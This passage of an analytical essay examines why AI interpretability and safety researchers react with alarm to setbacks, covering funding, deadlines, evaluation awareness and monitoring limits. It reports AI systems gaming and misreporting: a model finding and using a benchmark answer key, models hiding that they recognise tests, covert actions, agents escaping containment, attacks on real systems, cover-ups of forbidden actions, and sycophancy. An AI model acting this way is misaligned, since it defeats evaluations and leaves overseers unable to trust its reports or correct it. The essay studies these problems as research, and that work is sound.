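Some failures go unpublished even though nobody is hiding them. Peterson and Panofsky found that scientists often repeat a published experiment only because they want to use the result. If it doesn't work after a few tries, they move on. One endocrinologist said this happened about half the time, but he wouldn't call those findings wrong because his attempts had been too casual to prove anything. Scientists hear about such failures in private conversation. A post-training researcher does much the same thing by trying a new reward, seeing no improvement and going back to the old one.

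Company ownership can't be the whole explanation, however, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its failures in detail. The likely difference is that its results on sparse autoencoders gave competitors little help in building a better product, whereas a detailed account of what goes wrong in post-training might help them. If so, interpretability researchers would be expected to become less candid as their methods become more valuable.

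Goodfire may offer an early test of the funding explanation. Its researchers now make optimistic claims on behalf of a company with investors, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata may still be right about neurons, and his claim should be tested the same way as if he worked at a university. Nothing in the report suggests that the talks influenced what he wrote.

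### How to detect an influence

Almost everyone in these disputes had some interest in the outcome, so it is easy to show that a speaker stood to gain. But showing that money affected what researchers said would require comparing their statements before and after their funding changed.

For example, suppose that 4% of a group's papers describe their field as being in serious trouble. The group receives a large grant for reform, and the share rises to 10%. Among similar researchers who received no grant, it rises from 4% to 7% over the same years. The best estimate of the grant's effect is then

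(10 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 3 percentage points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that alarmed both groups, such as a famous failed replication. But the funder may have chosen people who were already becoming more worried, so it would help to know what applicants who narrowly missed a grant went on to write.

The same method could test whether commercial pressure discourages researchers from reporting negative results. If OpenAI or another company buys an interpretability start-up, one could count how often the start-up's researchers publish negative results before and after the sale, and compare them with researchers who stayed independent. A drop could also mean that their methods had improved. But if outsiders kept finding failures in those methods at the old rate while the start-up's researchers stopped reporting them, commercial pressure would be a much more likely explanation.

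## Does a safety purpose raise the alarm?

Many interpretability researchers want to use their methods to catch dangerous AI systems, and some think they will need to do so within a few years. This could explain why they take bad news harder than other researchers do:

1. If people rely on a method to catch dangerous behaviour, anything it misses could be very costly.
2. If dangerous systems may arrive soon, a method that improves slowly may not be ready in time.
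3. So a disappointing result gives a safety researcher more reason for alarm than it gives a scientist who studies the same method out of curiosity and has decades to spare.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a popular method has a fundamental fault. A false alarm would cost F, and staying quiet about a real fault would cost M. She should speak up if the probability of a fault is higher than

F / (F + M)

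A researcher who suspects a fault in a method can make two mistakes: raising a false alarm or staying silent about a real fault. If the two are equally bad, she should wait until a fault is more likely than not. If silence is nine times as bad, she should speak up whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. A safety researcher who thinks silence is nine times as bad and a curious scientist who thinks the mistakes are equally bad could therefore agree that the chance is 20%, and only the safety researcher would raise the alarm. Both would be right, but an outsider would learn less about the method from her alarm than from his, because she would raise it at a lower probability.

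A deadline matters too. If a setback adds three years to a ten-year project, the scientist finishes in thirteen years, but a safety researcher who expects to need the method in ten may have nothing to use by then.

### Amodei's deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave dates for this problem. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought watching a model's behaviour was no substitute, because a deceptive model can behave well. He compared it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

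Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability being able to provide this check-up within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, the check-up would be ready three to nine years after the systems that needed it. Anthropic's goal was more ambitious than Amodei's bet. It wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

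Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He was worried about how fast the rest of AI was moving, rather than disappointed with the research. He wanted more researchers to work on interpretability, and he wanted export controls on chips to give them another year or two. He also had a commercial reason for optimism, because Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win customers who need explanations.

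### How good is good enough?

A safety purpose can make even a successful experiment disappointing. In early May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might achieve, with a probability for each. The paper achieved the three he had thought more likely than not and none of the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour about as well as existing methods could.

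Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't, where p was the probability he had given that it would. The total was −0.74. The paper did three of the ten things, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, which means he had expected it to do between three and four.

That shortfall is small, and Casper's main complaint was about the standard of proof. He called the experiments brilliant but thought the paper relied on hand-picked examples and never showed that SAEs could compete with other tools on practical tasks. He had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was really for safety or was partly a way to look good to the public and governments. He also suspected that such publicity had encouraged a policy memo that dismissed safety worries by claiming interpretability had been solved. Readers objected that Anthropic's researchers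 had said plainly how much remained to be done. Casper largely accepted this but still thought the paper's broad claims contributed to the misunderstanding.

He wrote all this months before *AxBench* and the other negative results, so he wasn't reacting to them. His demand for baselines looks very reasonable in hindsight.

In 2026, Jacob Hilton expressed a similar fear when he complained that Nick Cammarata's post gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. According to Newsroom America, which drew on MIT Technology Review, the post came after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of containment, and the industry was eager for better oversight. A safety purpose evidently also makes people more eager for good news. If they believe too much of it, they may rely on a tool that doesn't work.

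Neel Nanda asked in 2025 how much interpretability could contribute even if the research went well. He had once accepted the argument that a deceptive AI can easily fake its answers but not its internal workings, so interpretability is a reliable way to catch it. He came to think that this argument depends on judging behavioural tests much more strictly than interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors too, and researchers who find no sign of deception in a model can't easily tell whether there was none or they missed it.

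High reliability is a very demanding standard. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attempts at sabotage, and its misses are independent. The chance that it misses at least one of 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A biologist would be delighted with an instrument that was right 99% of the time, but someone guarding against a catastrophe might not be.

Nanda doubted that any method would become reliable enough for AI far more capable than people, unless AI systems themselves made the breakthroughs. He thought interpretability could still be useful as part of a collection of imperfect methods that make different mistakes. Two methods that each miss 20% of problems would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same problems.

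In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda said he had become a convert to probes, a "really boring technique" that works. According to Wiblin's notes, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time "should help us muddle through" if researchers combine interpretability with other methods. Nanda considered this worth having, even though it would count as a failure if the goal were full reverse-engineering. His safety purpose made him stricter about declaring a model safe but more willing to accept a crude tool.

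### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like the one Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

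One reason he gives is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 could do much more without this reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this trend continues, researchers will need to look at the activations directly.

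Lindsey also points to cases in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Both of these reasons would apply even if full reverse-engineering had been going well. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, admitted in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made significant tactical errors. Slow progress may still have influenced Anthropic's decision, since a team close to fully understanding its models would have had less reason to change course. But a safety team can drop a long-term goal because the need for short-term help has grown, so a change of programme doesn't necessarily mean the old one had failed.

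### Potts's case for other purposes

Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, advised interpretability researchers to "diversify away from AI safety" and depend less on it as a justification for their work. He was optimistic that interpretability would help with safety in the long run, but he had no success story to point to at the time. Most gains in safety seemed to have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design.

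Potts found it easier to name interpretability successes that served purposes other than safety. In 2013, for example, researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better language models of a different type. If he is right, interpretability looks worse than it is because people judge it mainly by its contribution to safety, where it has had the least success.

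*Methodological disaster zone* traces the connection between interpretability and AI safety partly to a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger. Hubinger collected Chris Olah's arguments that understanding models would let people audit them and design them more deliberately, making dangerous behaviour easier to catch. These arguments helped justify spending on interpretability, and LessWrong, a forum where many readers worried about AI, became a centre for the research.

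The connection to safety also affected how long researchers were willing to wait. Google DeepMind's team, which had a deadline, gave full reverse-engineering about four years, only a tenth of Potts's lower guess at how long it might take. By that measure, the goal had hardly been tested. Potts regrets that the team's announcement made people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole, and researchers with no deadline had to deal with those doubts.

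Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was dangerous, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. Some tests already had a problem of this kind, because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises that it is being tested. Its output may mention that it seems to be in a test, but the problem is much harder to detect when the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

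In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a new method to look for unspoken awareness. One copy of a language model describes activations in words, and another copy tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery.

When Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was in a test and didn't say so. The team checked its findings with other methods because the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, and good reconstruction had already misled SAE researchers. This comes fairly close to the success story that Potts had been missing a year earlier.

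In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, described evaluation awareness as part of a "validity crisis". They distinguish three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures the intended quality. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the style of the questions which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore reflected its skill at exploiting the test as well as at research.
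- **Ecological validity** is whether the test conditions resemble ordinary use. A model may behave well in an artificial scenario and differently with a real customer.
- **Inference validity** is whether the results support the conclusions people draw from them. A low rate of deception in a test may not justify a claim about deception after release.

They cite these figures for how often models seemed to recognise a test:

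| Setting | Type of evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified coding problems | Internal signs | About 26% |
| A test of destructive coding | Internal signs | 16% |
| Real conversations with users | Internal signs | Under 1% |
| One alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 | The model said so | Roughly 9% |

The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method doesn't find signs of awareness everywhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues also conclude that unspoken recognition is much more common than spoken. That may well be true, but the 9% comes from a different test, so the table can't show it.

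Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. A model that recognises a coding benchmark might still write the same code. The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. When they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it took more covert actions, and when they added reasoning about being tested, it took fewer. Their earlier training to make models behave less covertly had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the tests.

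Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the problem with the difference

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in tests and P_D is the rate in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, well below a safety limit of 10%. If tests reduce scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −20 points and the rate in ordinary use is 25%. The model passes the test but is far above the limit once people are using it.

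Neither more tests of the same kind nor an average over a mixture of settings would reveal this. If half the settings look like tests, a model that misbehaves in all of those and no others has the same average rate of misbehavior as one that misbehaves half the time in every setting.

In Lindsey's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when the model's activations were edited. If the 8% is close to the rate in ordinary use, ED is about −8 points. This is only a guess, because editing activations may change the model's behaviour in other ways.

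If a model does something dangerous in a test, that still shows it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Claims about how often it would do so are much less secure. Vishwarupe and colleagues think tests of deception are the most vulnerable to being recognised, because deception is the behaviour a model then has most reason to hide.

This is the clearest case in which a safety purpose makes a setback more alarming. A little test awareness is often tolerable when comparing how well models write code, but not when checking whether a model would deceive its users. "Crisis" is still a strong word for evidence from a handful of incidents and models. Vishwarupe and colleagues use it in a technical sense, to mean doubt about what scores can show. They also call for reform, proposing an audit procedure that would limit what companies can claim.

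### Safety research without a crisis

If a safety purpose were enough to cause alarm, researchers who defend models against manipulated inputs should be among the most alarmed in AI. A tiny change to a photograph can make a classifier misidentify an object, and a carefully worded prompt can get a language model to ignore its safety training. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defences and others have broken them, often quickly.

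These researchers have been blunt about failed defences and careless testing, but they have mostly talked about attacks and defences rather than a crisis in their field. Typically, someone breaks a published defence, explains why it had looked stronger than it was, and asks future researchers to test against attackers who know how the defence works.

It probably helps that breaking another team's defence is a publishable achievement, and that both teams usually agree on whether the attack worked. Much of this research also concerned image classifiers in laboratories, where a failure put nobody in immediate danger. The work had a safety purpose but no urgent deadline, so it doesn't show how the same people would have reacted under more pressure.

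Work on preventing the misuse of language models has higher stakes and real deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, to have an internal method by January 2027 for finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success, and met the goal in October 2026. Finding more failures was the target here, although a company's progress report is a poor guide to how worried its staff are.

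Interpretability researchers can also report losing to a baseline without alarm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons could help with safety work. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A very similar result had helped turn Google DeepMind's team away from SAEs. Shone and Dunlap included theirs in their opening summary, alongside better results for steering and for finding hidden behaviours in models.

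The purpose was the same in both cases, but the expectations were very different. Google DeepMind's team had invested heavily in SAEs and expected them to win. Shone and Dunlap used neurons that already existed in the model and needed no extra training or labels, so it was hardly surprising that a trained classifier did slightly better.

Custom may also matter. *Methodological disaster zone* associates LessWrong with a philosophy that values updating beliefs in a controlled way as new evidence arrives. Researchers who write for such an audience may announce a change of mind that others would make quietly. People who fear AI may also be more likely to go into safety research and to worry about its setbacks. Either tendency could produce the same pattern as a deadline, and the existing evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

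### Alarm without a safety purpose

Researchers also raise the alarm when safety is not the issue. Andrej Karpathy complained of an "evaluation crisis" because he no longer knew how good the models were, and most of the disputes that followed concerned scores for chat, coding and reasoning. Evaluation awareness later added to the concern, but talk of a crisis was already common by then. The reinforcement learning researchers who wrote of a "reproducibility crisis" in 2018 were mainly worried about comparisons between algorithms.

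Post-training is the hardest case to classify. Its researchers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so some of their work has an obvious safety purpose. But the disputes of 2025 were mostly about whether training had really improved models' maths, and the safety explanation predicts calm about disputes of that kind.

A better test is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. Potts calls this safety-adjacent. As far as the public knows, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, looked for the causes without any special interpretability method, and fixed it by improving the post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). When a model hides deception during tests, by contrast, researchers can't see the fault and have no way to correct it.
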